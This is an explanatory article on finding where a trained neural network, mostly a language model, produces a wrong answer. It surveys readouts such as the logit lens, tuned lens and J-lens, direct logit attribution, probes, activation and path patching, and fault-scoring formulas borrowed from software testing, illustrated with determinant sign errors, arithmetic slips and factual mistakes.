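# Locating errors inside a trained neural network

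## What it means to locate an error in a neural network

Error localisation is the search for the parts of a trained neural network that are responsible for a particular wrong output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Most current work concerns large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers need to see the intermediate values of the computation, and preferably be able to change them, so those outside the large companies mostly work on models whose developers have released the weights.

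*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a typical case. Qwen-2.5-72B had to compute the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, a single number calculated from its sixteen entries, and answered 323 instead of 83. The model's written working expands the determinant into four terms, whose signs should be plus, minus, plus, minus. All the multiplications are right, but the model wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term. This changed a contribution of −120 to +120 and made the total 240 too high.

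Agarwal and colleagues attribute that minus to the last few of Qwen's 80 layers, chiefly layers 75 and 78. This doesn't explain why the minus arose. In Llama-3.3-70B, which also has 80 layers, the layers that contribute most to the written sign are in nearly the same place, at 77 and 79. However, Qwen's layer 75 pushes towards minus even in solutions where the model correctly goes on to write a plus, while Llama's layer 79 reinforces whichever sign the model is about to write. A localisation is a claim that particular parts of a network are responsible for a particular output. The two models have nearly the same location but differ in mechanism, which is the computation that leads from input to output, including what the parts represent and how they interact.

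### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols; a minus sign can be a token, and so can the pair of brackets "})". A table of learned numbers, the embedding table, supplies a vector for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update at each layer as a plain addition:

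vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector after the last layer equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks.

An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. Heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. The MLP block handles every position separately. Each of its neurons compares the incoming vector with a learned pattern and adds a learned vector to the stream, scaled by how well the two match. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

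At the end the model compares the final vector with a stored vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison yields a score per token, the logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. For an error, the useful quantity is usually the logit difference, the score of the right token minus the score of the wrong one. Since the final vector is a sum, this difference is a sum too:

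logit difference = (u(right) − u(wrong)) · (embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs)

Both formulas leave out the rescaling that a transformer applies to the vector before each block and before the final comparison. If we ignore that rescaling, every head and every MLP block has its own share in the logit difference, and it makes sense to ask which of them pushed it toward the wrong answer. These shares cover only direct contributions. An early component can also cause an error by changing the input to later components, and the effect then appears in their shares.

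### Levels of location

A localisation can name places of quite different sizes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey most of them and what each is good for:

- An input position, meaning the token at which the computation goes wrong or from which the misleading information comes.
- A layer, or the attention or MLP block inside it. A model has only some dozens of layers, so even slow methods can test them all. But a layer has many jobs at once, and its number alone explains little.
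- An attention head. The small version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 144. Most heads serve several functions.
- A neuron. Neurons are easy to list and test one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Usage varies, too: Zhang and colleagues reserve the word for units inside the MLP block, while Mueller and colleagues apply it to any single number in an activation vector.
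- A direction, which is a weighted combination of such numbers. Directions often match human concepts better than neurons do. There are infinitely many of them, so finding one takes extra machinery, such as a probe (a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations).
- A weight, one of the learned numbers that stay fixed whatever the input. Activations belong to one run of the model; weights take part in all of them.

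One error can have a different location at each level. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model gets it wrong when the prompt has a question-and-answer layout and right when the layout is plainer. The pass through the network that produces the wrong answer is the failing run, and the pass that produces the right answer is the reference run to compare it with. Sandoval first translated the residual stream into token probabilities at every layer. The two runs diverged at layer 25 of 32, where the first token of the right answer had a probability of 22.2% in the reference run and 0.3% in the failing run.

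Copying whole layers from the reference run into the failing run around that point produced gibberish. Copying the attention output alone repaired the answer, but only at layer 10. Within that layer, copying just the MLP block or any single head did nothing, while copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads was enough to repair it. Whether the error is in layer 25 or layer 10, and whether it is in the heads when no single head matters, depends on the level examined and the method used. The evidence from this case is thin. Its thousand trials repeat one question with random sampling switched off, so they amount to little more than one trial. Of the five pairs of numbers that Sandoval tried, two produced the error, and the repair worked on one of those two.

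### Three meanings of "the source"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "source". It can mean the place where relevant information was lost or distorted, the place where the wrong token began to score higher than the right one, or the weights responsible for the error, and these may be in different parts of the network.

Distortion can happen very early in a network. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines a model that takes both sound and text, using 73 clips that the model answers correctly from the sound but wrongly from a written caption. In 58.9% of the caption runs, the wrong concept became dominant within the first fifth of the network's depth, and the later layers carried it forward unchanged. In those runs, a search confined to the late layers would find the wrong answer but not where it began.

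Sign errors show the opposite pattern. Agarwal and colleagues tested five models on determinants and integrals and measured how far the sign the model wrote was ahead of the other sign at each layer. Depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100% of the errors that their readout could follow. Among 703 determinant errors, they found only 26 in which the model had settled on the wrong sign earlier and kept it. They found no evidence of a mistake inherited from the middle layers. Correct signs mostly emerged in the same late layers. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes something similar for questions that take several steps of reasoning. Right and wrong predictions largely share the attention heads that write the answer, and those heads carry signals for both candidates, but in the errors the wrong signal is stronger.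 The place where the wrong token wins may therefore be working correctly, and may only be passing on evidence that favors the wrong answer.

Attributing an error to weights is harder, because the model also uses those weights when it is right. In the determinant error, for example, the embedding of the token just before the wrong sign is a poor explanation for the mistake. That token was "})", and in Qwen its embedding favours minus over plus by almost five logits before any layer has run. But this bias is fixed in the embedding table, so it is equally present in correct solutions. The middle layers also remove it before the late layers favour minus again.

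*Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that deleting the 0.01% of neurons most biased towards the digit 1, which language models tend to overuse, corrected some wrong numerical answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with differences across test sets ranging from −0.09 to +0.59 percentage points for Llama2-7B and from −1.42 to +0.11 for Mistral-7B. A neuron that contributes to one error is evidently useful elsewhere.

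Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Qwen's habit comes from mathematical writing, which marks negative numbers but not positive ones. Tracing an error to training data is a different task from locating it inside the network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately as training-data attribution.

### What a location is good for without an explanation

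The most obvious use of locating an error is to repair it. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) traces fabricated bibliographic details to particular sets of neurons. Silencing them raised the accuracy of titles by 6.5 percentage points and of author names by 6.2, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made all five citation fields worse. For the journal or conference name, the two interventions had hardly distinguishable effects. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which switching off a single attention head, head 23 in layer 11, corrects a factual answer. When asked for the disorder that makes people suddenly fall asleep, the model changed its answer from cataplexy to narcolepsy. These examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often the intervention works or what harm it does elsewhere,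 but they do show that one can correct an answer without knowing what the head computes.

A location also narrows the search for an explanation, much as programmers rank suspicious lines of code before reading them. Testing every component separately takes a run of the model for each, so Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on causal localisation, recommends starting with whole layers, then testing the heads and neurons inside the layers that matter, and only then testing those components position by position. This is a sensible way to save runs, but it can miss the right layer. In Sandoval's case, replacing the whole of layer 10 failed and replacing part of it succeeded, so a search that discarded layers after the coarse test would have discarded layer 10.

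Locating errors also helps distinguish ones that look the same in the output text. A model can give a confident wrong answer because a caption misled it in its first layers or because a sign went wrong in its last ones. An early error is a reason to examine what the model took from its input, and a late error is a reason to examine how it chose between candidates it already had.

### From causal mediation to debugging

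Mueller and colleagues begin their history of looking inside neural networks in 1986, when the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, also interpreted its small networks weight by weight. This became impossible as networks grew. By the late 2010s, researchers were instead training probes on the activations of language models, and they found a great deal of information there. But a probe can only show that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

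Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied a method from medical statistics that addresses use directly. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and the patient takes aspirin for them, which has effects of its own. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin from the rest. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change ran through a given neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse, set that one neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man, and measured the ratio again. Researchers can run the same network with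 and without a change as often as they like, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

The effects were concentrated. In the small GPT-2, changing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The strongest effects among neurons were in the embeddings and the first layer. Vig and colleagues used different sentences for heads and for neurons, so part of this difference may come from the data.

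Later work followed their approach, including the causal tracing of facts in 2022. By mid-2024, researchers could also search large models for directions using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The work also moved closer to ordinary debugging. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented Monitor, an interface that attaches plain-language descriptions to neurons so that users can investigate puzzling behaviour. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied sparse-autoencoder directions to harmful or otherwise misaligned outputs in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). In the alignment assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with sparse-autoencoder features and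 with attribution graphs, which chart how internal features influence one another and the output.

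## Reading where the wrong answer forms, without intervening

A readout records a network's activations during an ordinary run and turns them into something a person can interpret, such as a score for each neuron or a word for each layer. Readouts don't change the run, so they usually take less compute than methods that alter a component and run the model again. For the same reason, they can't show whether changing a component's behavior would have changed the answer.

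### Fault scores from software testing

Software engineers worked on a similar problem first. Spectrum-based fault localisation runs a program on many tests, records which parts of the code each test executes, and gives high scores to the parts that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) credits Tarantula, a tool from 2002, with making the idea concrete for developers by colouring lines of source code according to their score. A later formula, Ochiai, came from molecular biology and was more accurate on several benchmarks.

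*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the Tarantula score with a short program that calculates a fee. One line incorrectly multiplies by 0.20 instead of 0.10. Both failing tests execute that line and none of the three passing tests does, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.0. The check just before it, on whether the amount is above 200, is correct but has the second-highest score, 0.75, because every test that reaches the faulty line must first execute the check.

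Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, replaced the lines of code with neurons. A neuron counts as active on an input if its output is above a chosen threshold. Suppose there are F failing and P passing inputs, and the neuron is active on f of the failing ones and p of the passing ones. The two scores are then:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Take a network that gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong, and a neuron that is active on 8 of those 10 and on 12 of the other 90. It is active in 80% of failures and about 13% of successes, which makes its Tarantula score 0.80 / 0.93, or about 0.86. Its Ochiai score is 8 / √(10 × 20), or about 0.57. Two more neurons from the same imaginary network show how the formulas differ:

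| Failing inputs on which the neuron is active | Passing inputs on which it is active | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Tarantula puts a neuron that was active only once, on a failing input, at the top of the list. Ochiai ranks it no higher than a neuron that is always active. Even the neuron in the first row, a strong suspect by both formulas, was active on 20 inputs, 12 of which the network got right.

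Eniser and colleagues tried the scores on small image classifiers. Those for handwritten digits had fewer than 28,000 learned parameters each. Since nobody knows which neurons are faulty, they tested their suspects indirectly, by slightly altering correctly classified images to increase the suspects' activations. In one digit network with ten suspects, accuracy on the altered images was between 20 and 23%, depending on the formula, compared with 75% when they chose ten neurons at random. Strongly activating the suspects therefore causes errors, but this isn't evidence that they caused the network's original errors. The choice of formula also mattered. On one network for colour photographs, a third formula called D* placed most of the suspects in the early layers, whereas Tarantula did not, and on the photograph networks D* did no better than random choice.

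Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the activity threshold is arbitrary and that scoring neurons one at a time ignores how a fault spreads through connected neurons. They score whole pathways instead, and report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. They also raise the more basic difficulty that a misclassification, unlike a wrong fee returned by a program, doesn't have to mean that any part of the network is defective, because no classifier is right every time.

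*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) compares each failing input with inputs that the network classifies correctly. For each class, the method looks for a pattern of on and off neurons shared by many correctly classified inputs. It then marks as suspect the neurons whose state on the failing input differs from the pattern for the correct class. In the paper's worked example, a tiny network assigns an input to class 1 instead of class 0. Whenever the network correctly chooses class 0, one neuron in the second hidden layer is off and its neighbour is on. On the failing input both are on, so the neuron that should be off is the suspect.

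Usman and colleagues score each of a suspect neuron's incoming weights to choose which to change. They multiply the weight by the activation passing through it, take the average size of this product over the failing inputs, and subtract the average over the passing ones. In the example, changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches the neuron off and corrects the answer. But comparing which neurons are on and off finds nothing for another misclassified input, because its pattern is identical to that of a nearby input that is classified correctly. For that input, they had to change a weight in the last layer.

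The full repair procedure raised accuracy by as much as 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data, where an attacker had planted the fault through the training set, and by 10.40 points on inputs designed to fool the network. It raised ordinary accuracy by 0.20 points. The method did best where there was a specific fault to find.

Little of this has carried over directly to language models. In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that repair methods for older networks won't work on language models, which differ too much in structure, in how they work and in size. They still look for "buggy neurons", in models that write code, but they rank neurons by activation multiplied by gradient instead of counting how often each one is active. Kanwal and colleagues use 34 of the counting formulas for another purpose, applying them to the regions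 of space that a robot's arm passes through. The best formulas separate failed from successful movements with a score of 0.704, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Other fault localisation tools search the program that builds and trains the network rather than the trained network. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) tested four of them. The best average recall (the share of known faults that a tool found) was 0.31, and the best average precision (the share of a tool's reports that were right) was 0.23.

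### The logit lens

A language model has a more convenient readout built in, since its last step already turns a vector into scores for words. The logit lens, in use since 2020, applies that step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the residual-stream vector after the chosen layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final comparison, and W is the table of every token's vector *u*. The softmax function turns the resulting logits into probabilities. The lens takes one vector and returns a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer. At the last layer, the result is the model's actual output.

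Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction develops. Barez and colleagues describe early layers as usually spreading the probability over many tokens and later ones as narrowing it down. In a twelve-layer model reading "A B C A B", for instance, the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and reach first place at the end. When the model gets the answer wrong, the same readings show the layer where the wrong token overtakes the right one. Sandoval used this kind of reading on the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 and found the divergence at layer 25.

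That layer number depends partly on the lens. The logit lens relies on the middle layers representing a concept along the same direction as the last layer, which they often don't. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that decoding accuracy in the middle layers is about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a learned translation for its layer. The tuned lens also shows one computation starting six layers earlier. Someone using only the logit lens would have placed it in layers 9 to 11 and mistaken everything before that for noise.

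The top-ranked words in the earliest layers are mostly rare tokens, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that they are hard to trust. The logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and on questions with an unstated intermediate step it tends to skip ahead to the final answer. In a failing run the final answer is wrong, so a tuned lens could make the error seem to form in an earlier layer than it does. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* provides some evidence in the lens's favour. It checked whether the early readings were a side effect of training the lens, and found that they reflected information in the layers themselves.

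Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a lens that doesn't learn from the final answer. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on the effect that a small change to the vector at a given layer would have on the final vector, at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts, which gives one matrix J per layer:

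J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, the J-lens returns words that the vector tends to make the model write at some point, whereas the logit lens returns the most likely next word.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the J-lens and the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the position of the city, the state was among the J-lens's top five words from about layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. Someone using only the logit lens could easily miss that the model had worked out "Texas" at all.

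The J-lens can only return single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect an average Jacobian to behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. This is a particular problem when studying a single failing run, because the lens describes a vector's average effect across other texts, and the failing run may be unusual.

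Lenses can also help find the position of an error in a longer answer. Zahedi and colleagues had Gemma solve questions step by step and applied lenses at the positions of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. For questions about a single fact, the answer was already the top word somewhere in 89 to 92% of cases, depending on the lens. This fell to 39 to 43% for questions that combine two facts, and to 5 to 7% for puzzles about putting objects in order. These figures cover only questions the model got right, but if wrong answers form the same way, the model will often make a mistake at an earlier position than the written step that contains it.

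### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens shows the running total of the logit difference after each layer, and direct logit attribution shows each component's contribution to it. The difference here is the wrong token's logit minus the right token's, so a positive contribution favours the wrong token.

The final normalisation complicates this slightly. In the models that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, study, it divides the final vector by a scale *s*, the root mean square of the vector's own entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The gain is fixed, so it can go into the comparison between the two tokens. Let *d* be u(wrong) − u(right), with each entry multiplied by its gain, and let *v* be what a component adds to the residual stream. Then:

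contribution of the component = (d · v) / s

Suppose we divide a model into three parts: its attention blocks, one late MLP block, and everything else. Their products d · v are −1.0, +3.6 and +1.4. Dividing by *s*, which is 2, gives contributions of −0.5, +1.8 and +0.7, so the wrong token leads by 2.0. The attention blocks pushed toward the right answer, and the late MLP block contributed most to the wrong token's lead.

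However, if we subtract the MLP block's 1.8, the wrong token still leads by 0.2, so the largest contributor doesn't decide the outcome alone. The subtraction also doesn't predict what would happen if we actually removed the block. The contributions add up to the lead only because the calculation holds *s* at its value in this run. Since *s* depends on the whole final vector, removing a block would change *s* and rescale every other contribution. Any later components would also receive a different input and might produce different outputs.

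The same calculation works at every level, from whole layers to single neurons. Agarwal and colleagues used readouts by layer and by component to locate sign errors in the last layers. Gu and colleagues applied the calculation to neurons in models that write code. In one of their examples, a new release removed a parameter from the Python function wait_for. The model still passes that parameter, so it predicts a comma where it should close the bracket. They scored each neuron by adding up the sizes of its contributions to such contrasts between tokens, regardless of which token each contribution favoured.

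The top-ranked neurons overlapped by only 15 to 20% with those that contribute most to a calculated correction of the same error, counting the neurons in both sets as a share of the neurons in either. Two unrelated sets would overlap by about 2%, so the scores are informative, but the overlap never exceeded 29% in 1,332 cases. A neuron gets a high score if it is active and already writes strongly along the contrast between the two tokens. It must also be active to carry a correction, but what it wrote before doesn't matter.

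The comparison set comes from Gu and colleagues' own method of calculating corrections, so it isn't an independent record of the faulty neurons. A low overlap with it doesn't make the ranking useless for repair, because edits to any of many different sets of neurons can correct the error. But the low overlap does mean that the neurons that produce the wrong token are largely different from those best suited to fixing it.

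### Probes

Researchers use lenses and direct logit attribution to look for tokens that the model might write. They can train a probe to look for anything they can label, and the probe's accuracy on new examples shows how easily the information can be read from that part of the network.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers, handles additions such as 327 + 471. They took the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. At every layer, they trained separate probes to predict the first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the correct answer. Half of the 800 additions were ones that the model got wrong.

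In the last layers, the probes for the model's own digit reached about 92% accuracy, and the probes for the correct digit did about as well. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's answer would have gotten the correct digit about half the time. The activations must therefore contain information about the correct result even when the model writes something else. The test set had 240 additions, so these percentages could be off by about three points.

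The result also depended on the type of probe. A probe that fitted the digit's value along a straight line failed at every layer. Another probe placed the ten digits around a circle, like hours on a clock face, and read the digit as an angle. It did as well as a small neural network. Someone who had tried only the straight-line probe would have wrongly concluded that the layers didn't encode the digit.

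A probe might do the addition itself. If the vector contains 327 and 471, a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to add them even if the model hadn't. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. Probes at such early layers still couldn't predict the sum well, and only probes much deeper in the network could. This is evidence that the probes aren't doing the addition, but it isn't conclusive, because later layers might hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model doesn't fully use than that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

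Next, Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's first digit would be right. Most were over 90% accurate in the later layers, and some came close to 95%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on bare additions also detected wrong steps in worked solutions to word problems with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers then asked the model to redo the steps that a probe had flagged, which corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones.

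A probe can be used to predict an error and to measure how early signs of it are readable, without locating where the error arises. It works best at the layer where the information is most accessible, which isn't necessarily where the computation went wrong. Finding the correct digit in a late layer also doesn't show that the model had the answer and then lost it, because later components may never have been able to use the digit in that form.

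### Readable but not used

Zahedi and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information their lenses found. On the Dallas question, "Texas" is readable at the city's position and, from layer 23, also at the last position, where the model is about to write its answer. They edited the vector at each position, replacing the correct state's direction with another state's. At the city's position, this produced the other state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last position, it did so in at most 8%. When they replaced Texas with California there, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". Although the lens shows the same word at both positions, the model works out the capital only from the one at the city.

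A network can also use information that a lens fails to read. With prompts that ask for a word's opposite, the J-lens ranked the word only about 200th at the word's own position in layer 4. Yet when Zahedi and colleagues replaced the whole vector at that position with the one from a prompt about a different word, the answer changed accordingly in 80% of cases. The absence of a wrong idea from a lens's readout at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer played no part in the error.

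The hardest errors to locate with readouts are those where a component failed to act. Gemma answered only 25 of the 46 questions about American cities correctly, and most of its mistakes stopped at an intermediate step, such as answering "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. Direct logit attribution would point to whatever component wrote "Florida", although that step was correct. The component that should have turned Florida into Tallahassee may have contributed nothing, in which case its score would be near zero. A lens or a probe could show that "Tallahassee" was missing, but not which component should have supplied it. Of the methods above, only NNrepair's can flag a neuron that was off when it should have been on, because it compares the failing run with runs that gave the right answer.

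## Activation patching: exchanging activations between a failing and a correct run

Activation patching can also find components that failed to act, because it uses activations from a run where the model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, but "Tallahassee" when the question is reworded. Researchers can copy one activation at a time from the second run into the first and see which copy changes the answer. Vig and colleagues applied this method to neurons and attention heads in 2020, and Sandoval used it to study the question about 9.8 and 9.11.

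### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the general recipe. Applied to an error, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the failing input and on the reference input, and store the activations from both passes.
2. Start the failing input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, replace its activation with the stored one from the reference run.
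3. Let the model finish the pass, so that every later component works with the changed value.
4. Score the output, usually by its logit difference.
5. Remove the replacement, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next component or token position.

Because of step 3, patching also measures the indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses. An early head that passes wrong information to a later one gets a high score, because the later head recomputes its output from the repaired input.

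*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) warns that the routine for replacing activations can interfere with the routine for recording them, so that the model returns invalid numbers without an error message. A quick check is to patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing.

### How much of the gap a patch closes

Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually divide the change by the gap between the two runs. With the logit difference taken as right minus wrong:

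recovery = (patched − failing) / (reference − failing)

Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the failing run and +3 in the reference run, and one patch raises the failing run's difference to +1. The patch closes 3 of the 5 points between the runs, so the recovery is 0.6. The right token overtakes the wrong one when the difference passes zero, which in this example happens at a recovery of 0.4, so the patch corrects the answer unless a third token scores higher than both. In another pair of runs, with differences of −4 and +1, a recovery of 0.6 would only bring the failing run to −1, and the answer would still be wrong.

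Recovery can fall below 0 or above 1, as *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) points out for a number-comparison task. It is negative if the patch makes the error worse, and above 1 if the patched run favours the right answer more strongly than the reference run. It also becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ. If the gap between them is only 0.1 logits, a trivial change of 0.2 logits counts as a recovery of 2.

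The recoveries of separate components do not add up to 1. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines a failure in which the labels shown in a prompt's examples override the meaning of the item the model has to classify. In Pythia-1B, a small model with 128 heads, patching the four highest-scoring heads together recovered 87.6% of the gap. Patching the top eight together overshot the reference run, recovering more than 100%.

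### Choosing the reference run

A patch can only have an effect if the activation differs between the two runs, so the choice of reference run determines what researchers can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching picks out the parts that deal with the landmark. If it is the same sentence in Italian, patching picks out the parts that track the language, and the machinery for recalling the location may not show up at all because both runs use it in the same way. (Some researchers make the second run by adding random noise to the input instead of writing a second prompt.)

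The ideal reference input for studying an error differs from the failing input only in whatever triggers the mistake. Such an input can be hard to find, and many patching studies don't involve mistakes at all. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) wanted models that take both images and text to better judge whether one object is to the left or right of another. They patched between two images with the objects swapped and kept only the pairs for which the model answered correctly on both. The patching therefore included no failing runs, and the heads they found are ones the model normally uses to reach a right answer. Amplifying those heads' signal raised accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

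Activation patching can point to the wrong attention heads when the error comes from conflicting information in the prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that patching in activations from a run without the conflict removes the conflict itself. Any head that carries the misleading information will then look responsible, even if the real fault is in later heads that should have given it less weight. The paper uses direct logit attribution for this reason.

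The reference run also has to give a different answer from the failing run. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied three vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 68 to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, the logit lens showed the right answer as the top word at some middle layer. Zhang copied the residual stream from questions that the model had answered correctly into the failing runs. This corrected 0 of 50 errors in one model, 0 of 44 in another and at most 1 of 50 in the third. Zhang concludes that the models don't use the right answer that the lens finds in their middle layers.

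But Zhang only used pairs whose right answers differed, to rule out cases where a patch merely carries over the second question's answer. With yes-or-no questions, if the failing run says "no" and should say "yes", the other run correctly says "no" too. Because both runs give the same answer, there is hardly any gap for a patch to recover. We would therefore expect the patches to fail whether or not the model uses the information.

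### Two directions

Researchers can also put activations from the failing run into the reference run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call putting reference activations into the failing run denoising. Denoising shows which activations are enough to remove the error, while noising shows which are enough to produce it and therefore which components the right answer depends on.

Repairing a component in the failing run and breaking it in the reference run are different tests, and they can give different results. Suppose a component C writes the answer using information from two earlier components, A and B, both of which went wrong in the failing run. C might need both, for example if A supplies the state and B supplies the fact that the question is about a capital. Repairing A alone then doesn't correct the answer, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone in the reference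 run does make the answer wrong. If A and B instead supply the same information, C needs only one of them. Repairing either one then corrects the answer, and breaking either one alone has no effect because the other still works.

| What C needs | Put A's reference activation into the failing run | Put A's failing activation into the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (AND) | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
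| A or B (OR) | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |
| The sum of A and B | Logit difference partly recovers | Logit difference partly falls |

A search that only repairs the failing run will miss A and B in the AND case, and one that only breaks the reference run will miss them in the OR case. In both cases, the search reports only C. The two directions give different results when several components fail together. If A alone had gone wrong in the AND case, both would have found it.

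In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the disagreement to classify connections. They search in both directions and compare the results. Connections found only by breaking the good run belong to AND arrangements, those found only by repairing the bad run belong to OR arrangements, and the rest contribute additively. In the language models they tested, OR arrangements typically joined several backup routes for one function, while AND arrangements often joined routes with different functions that were all necessary.

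Using both directions can still fail if researchers change one component at a time. In Sandoval's case, any eight of sixteen heads were enough to repair the answer, but no single head was. If those heads work as a simple threshold, breaking one in the reference run would leave fifteen good ones, and the answer would stay correct. Researchers would have to break nine at once to see an effect.

A successful repair also doesn't mean that the error began at the repaired component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one later neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the bad run's prompt consists of random words, patching in the neuron's activation from the good run restores "Prize" even though the head is still copying the wrong word.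 This works because the neuron's activation already reflects the head's correct output. Patching the head alone doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is missing as well. Patching activations from the bad run into the good run finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words.

### Patching a connection instead of a component

When researchers replace a component's activation, every later component that reads it receives the new value. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Suppose patching A changes the output, and a later component, B, reads from A. A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A and B can give the same results in both cases, but path patching can distinguish them.

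Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method. To test the connection from a sending head to a receiving component, they use four forward passes:

1. Run the original input and store its activations.
2. Run a second input and store its activations.
3. Run the original input again, with the sending head set to its value from the second input and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiving component would now get as input.
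4. Run the original input once more, changing only the receiving component's input to the recorded value, and score the output.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every path through them. The MLP blocks between sender and receiver still recompute their outputs, so "direct" paths here include those that pass through MLP blocks.

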